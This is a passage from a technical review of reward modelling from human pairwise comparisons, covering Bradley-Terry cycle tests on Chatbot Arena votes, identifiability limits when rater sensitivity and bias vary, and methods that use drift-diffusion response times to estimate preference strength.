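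Xing measured the cyclic share, which is the fraction of the total squared log odds that the best-fitting set of rewards leaves unexplained, with pairs weighted by their number of votes. The cyclic share is 31% in the reversal example and was 4.2% in the Arena data.

Sampling noise alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which voters followed the fitted Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% had a share as high as the real one (p = 0.008). The excess remained significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it was no longer significant if the data also included pairs with few votes. Voters who cannot see a difference will often call a tie, so dropping ties removes many of the comparisons the theory is about.

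The misfit is also small. A vote can carry up to one bit of information, and the best set of rewards loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for noise. Single scores therefore summarize these votes closely, though not perfectly.

Limited attention is only one possible cause of log odds that don't sum to zero around a loop. Pooling voters who disagree can have the same effect, even if each voter follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose half the voters see a gap of 4 between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see none between A and B and a gap of 4 between B and C. Together they choose A over B, and B over C, 74% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.05 for each comparison. Every voter sees a gap of 4 between A and C, so the loop sums to 1.05 + 1.05 − 4 = −1.9. Pooling different prompts can also do this, since one model may be better at coding and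 another at poetry.

Xing split the votes by subject to look for a sign of attention. The excess was largest for coding (8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise), smaller for creative writing, and absent for mathematics. Xing says an attention account predicts this order because code is hard to evaluate. But the coding result was not statistically significant, and checking a mathematical argument also takes effort.

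Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used about 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether votes between related models are more or less decisive than the models' scores imply. They applied a multiplier to the score gap, which plays the role of β and is 1 for unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for different versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

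Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar wording got more decisive votes, and that pairs with very different lengths got less decisive ones. They take this as evidence against the attention account, which they read as predicting less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart. That reading is reasonable, but two answers with similar wording may instead be easier to compare because the few differences stand out, as with the missing warning in B and C. A model in which β can vary freely could fit either finding, so it is hard to refute with data like these.

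An older explanation from choice theory relies on correlated errors rather than effort. For example, a voter who overrates a confident tone will overrate two similar answers by about the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel in a comparison. If errors about unrelated models are independent, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors about two versions of one model.

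Ties also affect the multiplier for versions of one model, which fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues included all the ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions, against 35% for unrelated models. Voters who missed the difference between two versions may have called a tie, leaving decisive votes mostly from those who noticed it.

Correcting for the multipliers hardly changed the leaderboard. No model's score moved by more than 8 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. A multiplier of 1.37 would be enough to reverse a close pair in a three-option example like Xing's, but about 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated models, and these votes keep the scores from changing much.

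Neither study tests a reward model directly. An Arena score averages over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, as Sun and colleagues noted, each answer appears in only one comparison. A developer who wanted to run the cycle test would therefore have to collect all three comparisons for each set of three answers to the same prompt. The closest evidence comes from a public set of human judgements of summaries, where Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs of summaries by the same system. The effect was not clear in the training portion alone, and they regard the question as unresolved.

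### A bias that passes the test

Passing the cycle test does not make the rewards correct. Suppose β is 1 and each answer has a fixed appeal b that has nothing to do with its quality, such as its length. The default term for A over B is then b(A) − b(B), and the log odds are

(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B)).

This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward r + b, so the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero and the fit is perfect. The learned reward is the deliberative reward plus the appeal of length.

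For example, suppose A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and their lengths add 0, 1.5 and 1. The learned rewards are then 2, 2.5 and 1, so the model ranks B first. The developer could not detect the problem from the data, however many labels they collected. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% of biased data was enough to introduce a significant format bias, so a bias like this can matter even when it affects few labels.

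Other biases do leave cycles. Suppose raters add a fixed amount h to the log odds of whichever answer is longer, however small the difference. Given a long, a medium and a short answer of equal quality, the longer answer in each pair then has log odds of h, and the loop sums to h + h − h = h. This rule would fit the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues, who preferred the better document about as often whether it was slightly or much longer. The test would detect the bias with enough labels, but a Bradley-Terry fit would still learn most of it. If the short answer gets a reward of 0, the medium one would get 2h/3 and the long one 4h/3.

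So the test can show that a Bradley-Terry model of the raters is wrong, but a model that passes may still be wrong. The test also cannot detect the kind of mistake that worries developers most, in which all raters consistently prefer the same wrong features.

### Why more labels do not help

Reward, sensitivity (β) and default (η) affect a label only through the sum η + β × reward gap. Unlimited labels for a pair would determine this sum exactly but give no further information about its parts.

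Ten options form 45 pairs, so a complete dataset gives 45 log odds. These must determine 99 unknowns, made up of 9 rewards (the tenth is fixed at 0), 45 sensitivities and 45 defaults. More labels make the log odds more precise but don't add equations. As an extreme consequence, Xing proves that any rewards can fit any choice probabilities if the defaults are free.

In the reversal example with e at 0.4, the log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Two possible explanations predict every label equally well but differ on which answer a developer should want. The true one has rewards of 2, 1 and 0, uneven sensitivity and no defaults. Another has a constant β of 1, the Bradley-Terry rewards that put B first, and defaults of 0.52 towards A against B, 0.58 towards C against A, and 0.89 towards B against C.

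The information in a label about the reward gap, the sensitivity and the default has rank one, so the label constrains only one combination of the three. A larger neural network would not help, because the labels don't contain the information needed to separate them. A Bayesian prior would make one explanation more probable than the others, but the labels could never correct a wrong prior.

### The cost of low sensitivity

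Suppose now that the developer knows β, knows that there is no default, and wants only to find out which of two options is better. This is possible whenever β is above zero, but it can take a great many labels. Xing shows that with independent labels and a chance of error of at most α, the number needed is at least

4 × (1 − 2α)² / (β² × gap²).

The squares arise because the random error in the share of raters who choose the better option shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Near an even split, that share exceeds one half by about β × gap / 4. If the excess is one tenth as large, detecting it equally reliably takes a hundred times as many labels.

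The table gives the numbers for a reward gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%. The minimum applies to any method of analysis. The last column shows what a simple majority vote needs.

| Sensitivity β | Raters who choose the better option | Minimum number of labels | Labels needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

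Choosing comparisons more cleverly does not remove the limit. Xing extends the argument to learners that choose each comparison based on earlier labels, and finds that success depends on the total information that raters' attention puts into the labels. Doubling the sensitivity helps more than doubling the number of labels.

Low sensitivity also undermines the common rule of collecting more labels where raters are evenly split. The rule relies on Bradley-Terry with a fixed β, under which those labels are the most informative about the reward gap. But raters may also split evenly because they cannot see the difference. Suppose A is better or worse than B by 1, with equal chances. To someone who doesn't know which, the next label is equally likely to favour either answer, whatever the sensitivity. The information it provides about which answer is better falls from 0.16 bits when β is 1 to 0.0018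 bits when β is 0.1, and to zero when β is 0. A developer who sends raters back to evenly split pairs could spend most of the budget on comparisons that the raters have no practical chance of resolving.

All this assumes that the default is zero or known. With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, an unnoticed default of only 0.2 towards the worse option makes most raters choose that option.

### Preferences and irrationality in general

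The difficulty extends beyond comparisons and attention. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that is given exactly what a person would do in every situation and has to infer what the person values. The paper describes the person by a reward function and a planner, which includes all of the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, and the learner has access only to that behaviour.

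Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for every policy an AI system might follow, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Without assumptions about the planner, the system therefore has no policy that is safe under every reward function.

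One would normally deal with such a result by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together, and find that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
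- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

A believable account of a person is probably longer than these, since it has to specify many biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a learner found the believable account, it could not rule out one in which the reward's sign is flipped and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. That account produces the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

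The part of the argument about believable accounts is qualitative, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. But the sign flip applies exactly to the log-odds equation, since negating both β and every reward leaves β × gap unchanged. Xing rules this out by requiring β to be non-negative, which amounts to assuming that attentive raters tend to favour the better option. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as a mistake and observation cannot establish it. They expect that a few such assumptions could be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

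They also considered drawing assumptions from resource rationality, which could explain many biases as good use of limited computation. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice and objected that it would tie human goals to those of evolution. That objection is weaker for paid raters, who have a stated criterion to apply.

### Which restrictions would restore identification

The simplest restriction, and the usual one, is to assume that β is the same for all comparisons and that the default is zero. Labels then determine the rewards up to a shift and a scale. Repeated labels on loops of options (A against B, B against C, C against A) can test this assumption only in part, because length bias can pass the test.

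A weaker restriction allows each rater a different β but requires it to be the same across all of that rater's comparisons. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the raters' βs and the rewards together. With 50 raters and ten options, there are 59 unknowns and, if every rater judges all 45 pairs, 2,250 choice probabilities to estimate them from. The scale of the rewards is still undetermined, as it is with a single β, so the paper fixes their average size. Its model also lets β be negative, to represent raters who deliberately choose the worse option. This brings back the sign flip, so the developer has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

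The method requires a record of who gave each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed population. A separate β for each rater also doesn't help with a flaw that everyone misses, such as the dangerous dose in the earlier medical example, because the low sensitivity comes from the comparison itself and affects all the raters.

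The developer can account for differences between comparisons by tying β to something measured before looking at any labels. Bakshi and colleagues did this when they gave one multiplier to all pairs of related models of the same type, which replaced thousands of possible sensitivities with three. A reward modeller could let β depend on the length of the passage that a rater must check, and the data can then show whether sensitivity falls with length. But the result depends on choosing a good measurement, because a flaw that is hard to find for a reason other than length would still look like a small reward gap.

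Another possibility is that part of the default is known and can be measured. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added terms for length and formatting to its model of the votes, and the ranking of the language models changed. This does not prove that the measured part is a mistake, because longer answers may also be better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of emotional tone, likewise acknowledges that positive answers may also be of higher quality.

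An experiment can work better than a statistical correction. If developers randomly vary a feature that should not matter, such as which answer appears first, any effect of that feature on the choices comes from the default. Length is harder to vary this way because adding words usually changes the content too.

Questions about single answers provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models each answer with an average reward and a spread, which reflects how much raters' judgements of it vary. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine their values. Fang, Han and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions about each answer determine both its average and its spread. Suppose 84% of judgements put an answer above a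 threshold of 0, and 50% put it above 1. For a normal distribution, the average and standard deviation must then both be 1.

In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues took the answers to these questions from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These answers fix the scale, but they may share the raters' biases. Using hurried human raters instead would cause the same problem if they also judged single answers by length.

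Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices cannot reveal whether raters' valuations of different options rise and fall together. For example, if all options are equally good on average, raters split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. Asking raters to choose the best of three answers does identify the correlations, if valuations are normally distributed. That would help to separate errors that cancel between similar answers from other causes of uneven sensitivity, but raters who overlook a flaw in a pair may well overlook it among three.

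The remaining option is to measure effort or accuracy directly. Developers can have experts judge a sample of comparisons without a time limit and see how β and η vary across the sample. This relies on the normative assumption that the experts' considered verdicts are right. Developers can also record how long raters take, since response times contain information about a comparison that the label does not.

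## Response times as evidence of effort and strength of preference

Annotation software can easily record how long a rater takes over each choice. But these times are hard to interpret, because people answer quickly both when they have a strong preference and when they take little care. Most methods that learn rewards from response times treat quick answers as evidence of strong preferences.

### The drift-diffusion model

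Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain choices and response times together. In this model, a rater gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and keeps a running total. The total starts at zero and moves towards one option at an average speed called the drift rate, which is unrelated to drift in a rater's standards over a session. The rater chooses A if the total reaches a and B if it reaches −a, where the threshold a is how much evidence the rater wants before answering.

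Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, set the drift rate equal to the reward gap r between A and B. After time t,

evidence = r × t + noise,

where the noise has an average of 0 and a variance of t. The model then gives both the choice probability and the average time:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r.

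Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the options are equally good, the mean time is a².

The formula for the mean time has a short proof. The noise averages to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of choice is r × mean time. That evidence is always either a or −a, so its average is also a × P − a × (1 − P), which equals a × tanh(ar). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by r gives the mean time.

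The drift-diffusion model predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, with sensitivity β = 2a, where a is the decision threshold, so labels alone cannot distinguish the two models. The drift-diffusion model adds an explanation of why β varies. A rater under time pressure lowers the threshold, and so answers sooner and less consistently.

A resource-rational rater would set the threshold by weighing accuracy against time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, mention this interpretation, in which a person keeps learning about the options until learning more isn't worth the time. Suppose a correct label is worth 1 to the rater, who knows that the gap is 1 but not which answer is better. If each unit of time subtracts 0.18 from that value, the best threshold is 1 and the rater is right 88% of the time. If it subtracts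 0.46, the best threshold is 0.5 and accuracy drops to 73%.

### Quick because sure, or quick because careless

Suppose a hurried rater with a threshold of 0.5 judges a pair with a reward gap of 1, while a careful rater with a threshold of 1 judges a closer pair with a gap of 0.5. Both choose the better option 73% of the time, because 2ar is 1 in both cases. The hurried rater's mean time is 0.23 and the careful rater's is 0.92, four times as long, because mean time is proportional to a² at a given choice probability.

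The times therefore distinguish two cases that the labels cannot, but a developer still has to turn them into rewards. Most methods score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, which makes the average label tanh(ar). Then

average label / mean decision time = r / a.

If every rater has a threshold of 1, this ratio equals the reward gap. For the hurried rater, the ratio is 0.46 / 0.23 = 2, which is twice the true gap. A Bradley-Terry fit that also assumes a threshold of 1 underestimates the gap, because it estimates a × r, which is 0.5, half the true gap. The table shows both estimates for four cases.

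| Threshold a | True gap r | Picks the better option | Mean time | Gap estimated from choices alone | Gap estimated from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 | 2 | 0.5 |

Using times can therefore reverse a ranking that Bradley-Terry gets right. Suppose A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 1.5. A hurried rater (a = 0.5) compares A with C, and a careful one (a = 1) compares B with C. The estimates from choices and times are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, which wrongly puts A ahead. Choices alone give 0.5 and 1.5, which is the correct order. If the raters swapped comparisons, adding times would instead correct a ranking that choices alone get wrong.

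The table also shows why slow answers are not always more or less reliable than fast ones. Among the three cases with a gap of 1, slower raters are more accurate, but in the two cases with a threshold of 1, the slower answers are less accurate because the pair is closer. Treating slow answers as unreliable works only where pairs differ more in closeness than raters differ in care. A method that treats fast answers as signs of strong preference would misread the near-random fast answers in the earlier experiment on recognising human writing.

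When one rater with a steady threshold judges one pair, response time does not help predict whether a particular answer is right. Echenique and colleagues note that choice and response time are independent in this case, so mistakes take as long on average as correct answers.

With enough data on each rater, a developer could estimate the threshold a instead of assuming it. Half the log odds gives a × r, where r is the gap, and the ratio of average label to mean time gives r / a. Multiplying the two gives r², and dividing the first by the second gives a². For the hurried rater, r² is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a² is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so the gap is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, both correct. This method requires records that link labels to raters. It also requires the threshold to stay the same while the developer collects the data, and fatigue or a deadline could change it.

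Even if the threshold is known, response times cannot distinguish a hidden flaw from a small difference in quality. The drift rate is the speed at which the rater picks up evidence, and it matches the gap in deliberative reward only if the rater can see the difference. In the earlier medical example, the true gap is 2 but the dangerous dose is hard to notice. If the rater picks up evidence at a rate of only 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5, they choose the safer answer 55% of the time and take 0.25 units of time on average. A pair of summaries that really differ by 0.2 would produce the same choices and times. Response times can, however, distinguish a close pair from a careless rater. If the rater could see the flaw but stopped almost at once, with a threshold of 0.05 and a drift rate of 2, the choices would again split 55 to 45, but the mean time would be a hundredth as long.

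Response times could also worsen a bias towards cues that are easy to judge. A rater who judges by length can decide quickly and consistently, and the reward estimated from the ratio of labels to response times is then much higher for the longer answer.

### Times and gaps in a perceptual task

Checking whether real response times contain information about reward gaps requires a task in which the gaps are known. Xing reanalysed an experiment that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time trying to pick the one whose angle was closer to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in quality, on a scale from 0 to 3, for every choice.

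People became more accurate as the difference grew, roughly along a logistic curve. But the curve's steepness, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a difference of 1, the first person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. This sixfold spread is direct evidence against a single β for all raters, at least in this task. Xing does not attribute it to effort alone, since eyesight and attention would also affect the curve. Under the drift-diffusion model, response times could help separate these explanations, because higher thresholds should have made the more sensitive people slower, whereas sharper eyesight should have made them faster.

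Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Xing measured how many bits of information a single choice provides. The label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference regardless of direction. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the label but still very little, since identifying one of four sizes can take up to 2 bits. A developer would need response times from many comparisons to learn much about the size of the differences.

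The experiment also recorded where people looked. For a given difference in quality, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. This association resembles a default term, but people may look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

Xing argues that response times can distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to detect. The experiment supports only part of this. Response times fell as the visible difference grew, but every difference was in plain view, so the experiment didn't test large differences that raters could miss, such as a wrong dose buried in a paragraph.

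### Estimators that assume a common threshold

Li and colleagues studied a learner that chooses which questions to ask and must find a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. The learner asks the same questions repeatedly, divides the average label by the mean decision time for each question, and fits a linear reward function to the ratios. It does not need to know the threshold, because the threshold divides every reward by the same number, which leaves the favourite unchanged.

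Li and colleagues found that response times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time if the gap is 2 and 99.8% if it is 3. It takes many labels to tell those rates apart, but the mean time drops by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. Near a tie, choices are more informative than times. When the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the choice rate rises from 50% to 73%, while the mean time falls only from 1 to 0.92. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips look alike, but a customer may skip a disliked product faster than a tempting one.

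In simulations based on three datasets of people's choices, the learner made fewer errors with response times than without them. The learner chose the questions, so it could repeat them, which a reward modeller usually cannot do.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to data without repeated questions. They fix the threshold at 1 and train a model to predict the mean time t for each comparison. The obvious next step is to choose the reward gap r that minimises

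(label − r × t)²

on average over the data. But errors in the predicted time then go straight into the reward. If the true gap is 1 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimate is 0.91.

Their alternative uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate of the reward gap, r₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It minimises

(label − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

The middle term corrects for the difference between the recorded time and the predicted one. With unlimited data, the remaining error is

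estimated gap − true gap = (true mean time − t) × (true gap − r₀) / t.

The error in the final estimate is now the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate of the gap. If the predicted time is 10% too long and the first estimate of the gap is 0.8 instead of 1, the final estimate is 0.98. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. This loss also reduces the effect of small mistakes about non-decision time, the time people take to perceive the options before weighing them.

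The method reduces variance by using the decision time T to remove part of the randomness in the label. With a threshold of 1, the label (+1 or −1) equals the evidence at the moment of choice, which is r × T + noise, where r is the reward gap between the two options. Subtracting r × T leaves only the noise, whose variance is the mean decision time. When the gap is large, the rater decides quickly and little noise builds up. A Bradley-Terry fit is less precise for large gaps, because raters almost always agree and their labels give little information about the gap's size.

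The table applies Sawarni and colleagues' variance formulas to comparisons that all have the same gap.

| Reward gap | Comparisons needed with times | Comparisons needed for the same precision without times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 118 |
| 1 | 100 | 181 |
| 2 | 100 | 682 |
| 3 | 100 | about 3,360 |

Response times save the most comparisons on pairs where the better answer is already obvious. They save only about 15% on close pairs, where a reward model is most likely to get the order wrong. The savings on clear pairs can still help indirectly, because a neural network that learns from those pairs how much a factual error lowers an answer's reward can apply this to close ones.

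Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on about 500,000 images from the public Pick-a-Pic collection. For the images, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and simulated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model. The new loss gave more accurate rewards than Bradley-Terry and the simpler loss, which is expected when the data follow the drift-diffusion model exactly.

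In a further simulation, they varied the threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 without telling the learner its value. The error in the estimated rewards was 29% to 50% lower than with Bradley-Terry. The reward lost by choosing the worse option in new pairs was only about 15% to 20% lower, and the simpler loss function did almost as well by this measure. Every simulated rater in a run had the same threshold, so the learner could estimate r / a and lose only the scale of the rewards. The simulation therefore does not test what happens when some raters hurry and others do not.

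### Mixed groups of raters

Echenique and colleagues instead use response times to find the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4, so that B is better by 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, raters still choose A 54% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first. Response times reveal the difference in strength, because raters with the stronger preference, for B, take 0.12 on average, while those who prefer A take 0.19.

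Their estimator multiplies each label by a weight that depends on the response time, chosen so that the average weighted label equals the average reward gap. It works even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. Raters may have different preferences, but they must all have the same threshold, which the method estimates from the data. This assumption lets the method compare strength of preference between people. If the raters who prefer B answer quickly because they are in a hurry and taking less care, the method mistakenly gives them more influence.

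The estimate of the threshold relies mainly on the fastest answers. Over a very short time the reward gap has almost no effect, so the frequency of very quick answers depends almost entirely on how much evidence a rater needs before answering. But careless clicks are also very quick. Suppose the true threshold is 1.25 and 1% of 5,000 answers are clicks with no decision time. The paper's formula then gives an estimate of nearly zero. A developer would have to remove such clicks first, while keeping the genuine quick answers that the method needs.

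In simulations, the estimator kept improving with more data, while Bradley-Terry levelled off at a wrong answer. Echenique and colleagues also tested it on real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a small payment today and a larger one later. They scored each method by how closely the direction of its estimated average preference matched a reference direction, with 1 as a perfect score. With 5,000 choices, the estimator reached about 0.998 and Bradley-Terry about 0.994. The difference is small, and the reference direction was itself an average of Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices. People with higher thresholds make more consistent choices and therefore counted for more in that average, so the test cannot show whether differences in caution distort the result. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

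Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer on data from many raters so that it can predict the choices of a new type of rater from a few examples, without further training. They prove that a simple transformer cannot adapt correctly to every new rater from choices alone, but that it can if it also receives average response times from several people of the same type.

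Their conclusion that binary labels are insufficient is more general than their proof. With a fixed threshold and a linear reward function, ordinary logistic regression on enough of a new rater's labels would recover that rater's rewards up to scale. The limitation comes from the simple transformer, which applies one fixed linear rule to every rater. But GPT-2, a larger model, showed a similar weakness in their simulations. Adding response times raised its accuracy on unfamiliar raters from 69% to 88% and slightly lowered its accuracy on familiar types of rater, from 93% to 91%.

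They also used real response times from 42 people choosing between gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. With 16 examples from each new group, accuracy was 63% without times and 71% with them. With four examples, it was 58% and 61%. This is some of the best evidence that real times can improve predictions of people's choices, although the groups were small and the task was much simpler than judging an essay.

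Sun, Xu and Wei fix the threshold a at 0.5 and argue that any other value can be absorbed into the rewards. This is correct for choices, which depend only on a × r. But after the rewards are rescaled, the real mean response time is still 4a² times what the model predicts. If all raters have the same threshold, this factor only changes the unit of time. If new raters are more careful than those in the training data, the model will underestimate the strength of their preferences because they respond more slowly.

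### Comparing times only within a rater

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those made by a single rater in a single session, to avoid comparing one person's speed with another's. It ranks the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger reward gaps. Because the method uses only the order, it is unaffected if a rater takes twice as long over everything, and a break during one comparison affects only that comparison's position.

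The training loss extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Suppose a rater made two choices, and the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by s₁ in the faster one and by s₂ in the slower one. The probability of the observed ranking is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. Including it trains the model to favour the answers that raters chose, as well as to order the gaps correctly. If the model gives the faster choice a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the gaps raises the loss to 1.53. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix timed and untimed labels.

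This method handles the hurried and careful raters from the earlier example, as long as each keeps a constant threshold. At any constant threshold, a larger gap means a shorter mean response time. The method fails if a rater starts to hurry partway through a group, because it then ranks the later, careless answers as the strongest preferences.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and times, with at most 50 training comparisons and five groups that differed in speed. It matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. The gain depended on how they generated the times. Accuracy with all 50 comparisons rose only from 76.3% to 77.7% when choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model, but from 76.9% to 80.8% when the times followed the gaps more closely.

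Grouping was essential. With drift-diffusion data, ranking everyone's times together gave an accuracy of 69.9%, worse than ignoring times altogether. However, the simulation favoured the method. Kaufmann and colleagues made some groups slower by multiplying their times, which did not change how accurately those groups chose. Real raters who hurry would also make more mistakes, and they might hurry on only some comparisons.

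### Long texts and real annotation times

The studies so far used simulated times or choices that people can take in at a glance.

| Study | Response times | Material | Treatment of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated, from data on people's choices | Repeated simple choices | Unknown but constant |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Artificial data, generated images | Fixed at 1, or unknown but constant |
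| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated and real | Artificial data, money now or later | Unknown but the same for everyone |
| Sun, Xu and Wei | Simulated and real | Artificial data, gambles on food | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated and real | Artificial data, chatbot answers | May differ between groups |

Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers because raters spend most of the recorded time reading. Drift-diffusion models usually account for such time by subtracting a constant non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that this is common for images, but that the right amount for language may depend on the text. In Xing's perceptual task, the largest difference in quality shortened the response by 0.8 seconds, which is about the time it takes to read three words at 240 words a minute. If the effect were equally small for chatbot answers, even a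 small error in estimating reading time could hide it.

Subtracting a better estimate of reading time would not fully solve the problem, because raters gather evidence while they read. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate, but a rater may read a long answer for two minutes without finding any, then find a decisive error in the last paragraph. A rater who reads that far will respond late but with great confidence, while one who skips the paragraph will respond early and may choose the wrong answer. The slower rater has the stronger and better-founded preference, so a method that equates speed with strength would underestimate that preference and overestimate the faster rater's.

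Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on real annotation times from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Four people judged each pair, and the researchers trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. They compared times only if they came from the same annotator and involved texts of similar length, and ranked at most two comparisons together to limit the effect of noise. They trained reward models on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model and repeated each experiment 30 times.

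They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. For comparison, they replaced the response times with other signals of preference strength.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

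Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than Bradley-Terry. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, however, the model trained with response times was right 72.4% of the time and the one trained with random rankings 72.2%, compared with 70.9% for Bradley-Terry. The gain came from the way the ranking loss limits overfitting, and stopping the Bradley-Terry training earlier raised its accuracy to 74.2%.

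The success with agreement shows that the method can use a good signal of preference strength. However, collecting agreement takes much more labelling, with four labels per pair. With agreement, the method reached Bradley-Terry's final benchmark score using about 30% fewer pairs, but this count does not include the additional labels.

Response times in MultiPref were barely related to strength of preference. Within each annotator's work, the typical correlation between time and text length was 0.47. The correlation between time and agreement was −0.08, in the expected direction but very weak. It shrank to −0.05 when Kaufmann and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, so part of it arose because longer texts were harder to agree on.

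The way the dataset measured time may be partly to blame. Annotators also had to rate helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, state how strong their preference was, and justify it, and the recorded time included all of these tasks. Someone with a strong preference might decide in seconds and then write a long justification. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times could be more useful in datasets that ask only for a choice. Those times would exclude writing justifications but still include reading. To tell whether a fast choice reflects haste or a strong preference, developers would also need some comparisons with known answers, so that they could check whether each rater's fast choices are more or less accurate than the slow ones.

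## Giving unreliable comparisons less influence

A developer may suspect that some comparisons are less reliable than others, perhaps because raters had a long passage to check or answered implausibly fast. The developer can reduce the influence of those comparisons in two ways while keeping the logistic formula, either by lowering their sensitivity β or by leaving β unchanged and lowering their weight in the loss. Both methods are called downweighting, but they can produce different rewards.

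### Lower sensitivity and lower weight

With sensitivity β, one label adds this much to the loss:

−log logistic(β × gap),

where the gap is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. With weight w and β left at 1, it adds

−w × log logistic(gap).

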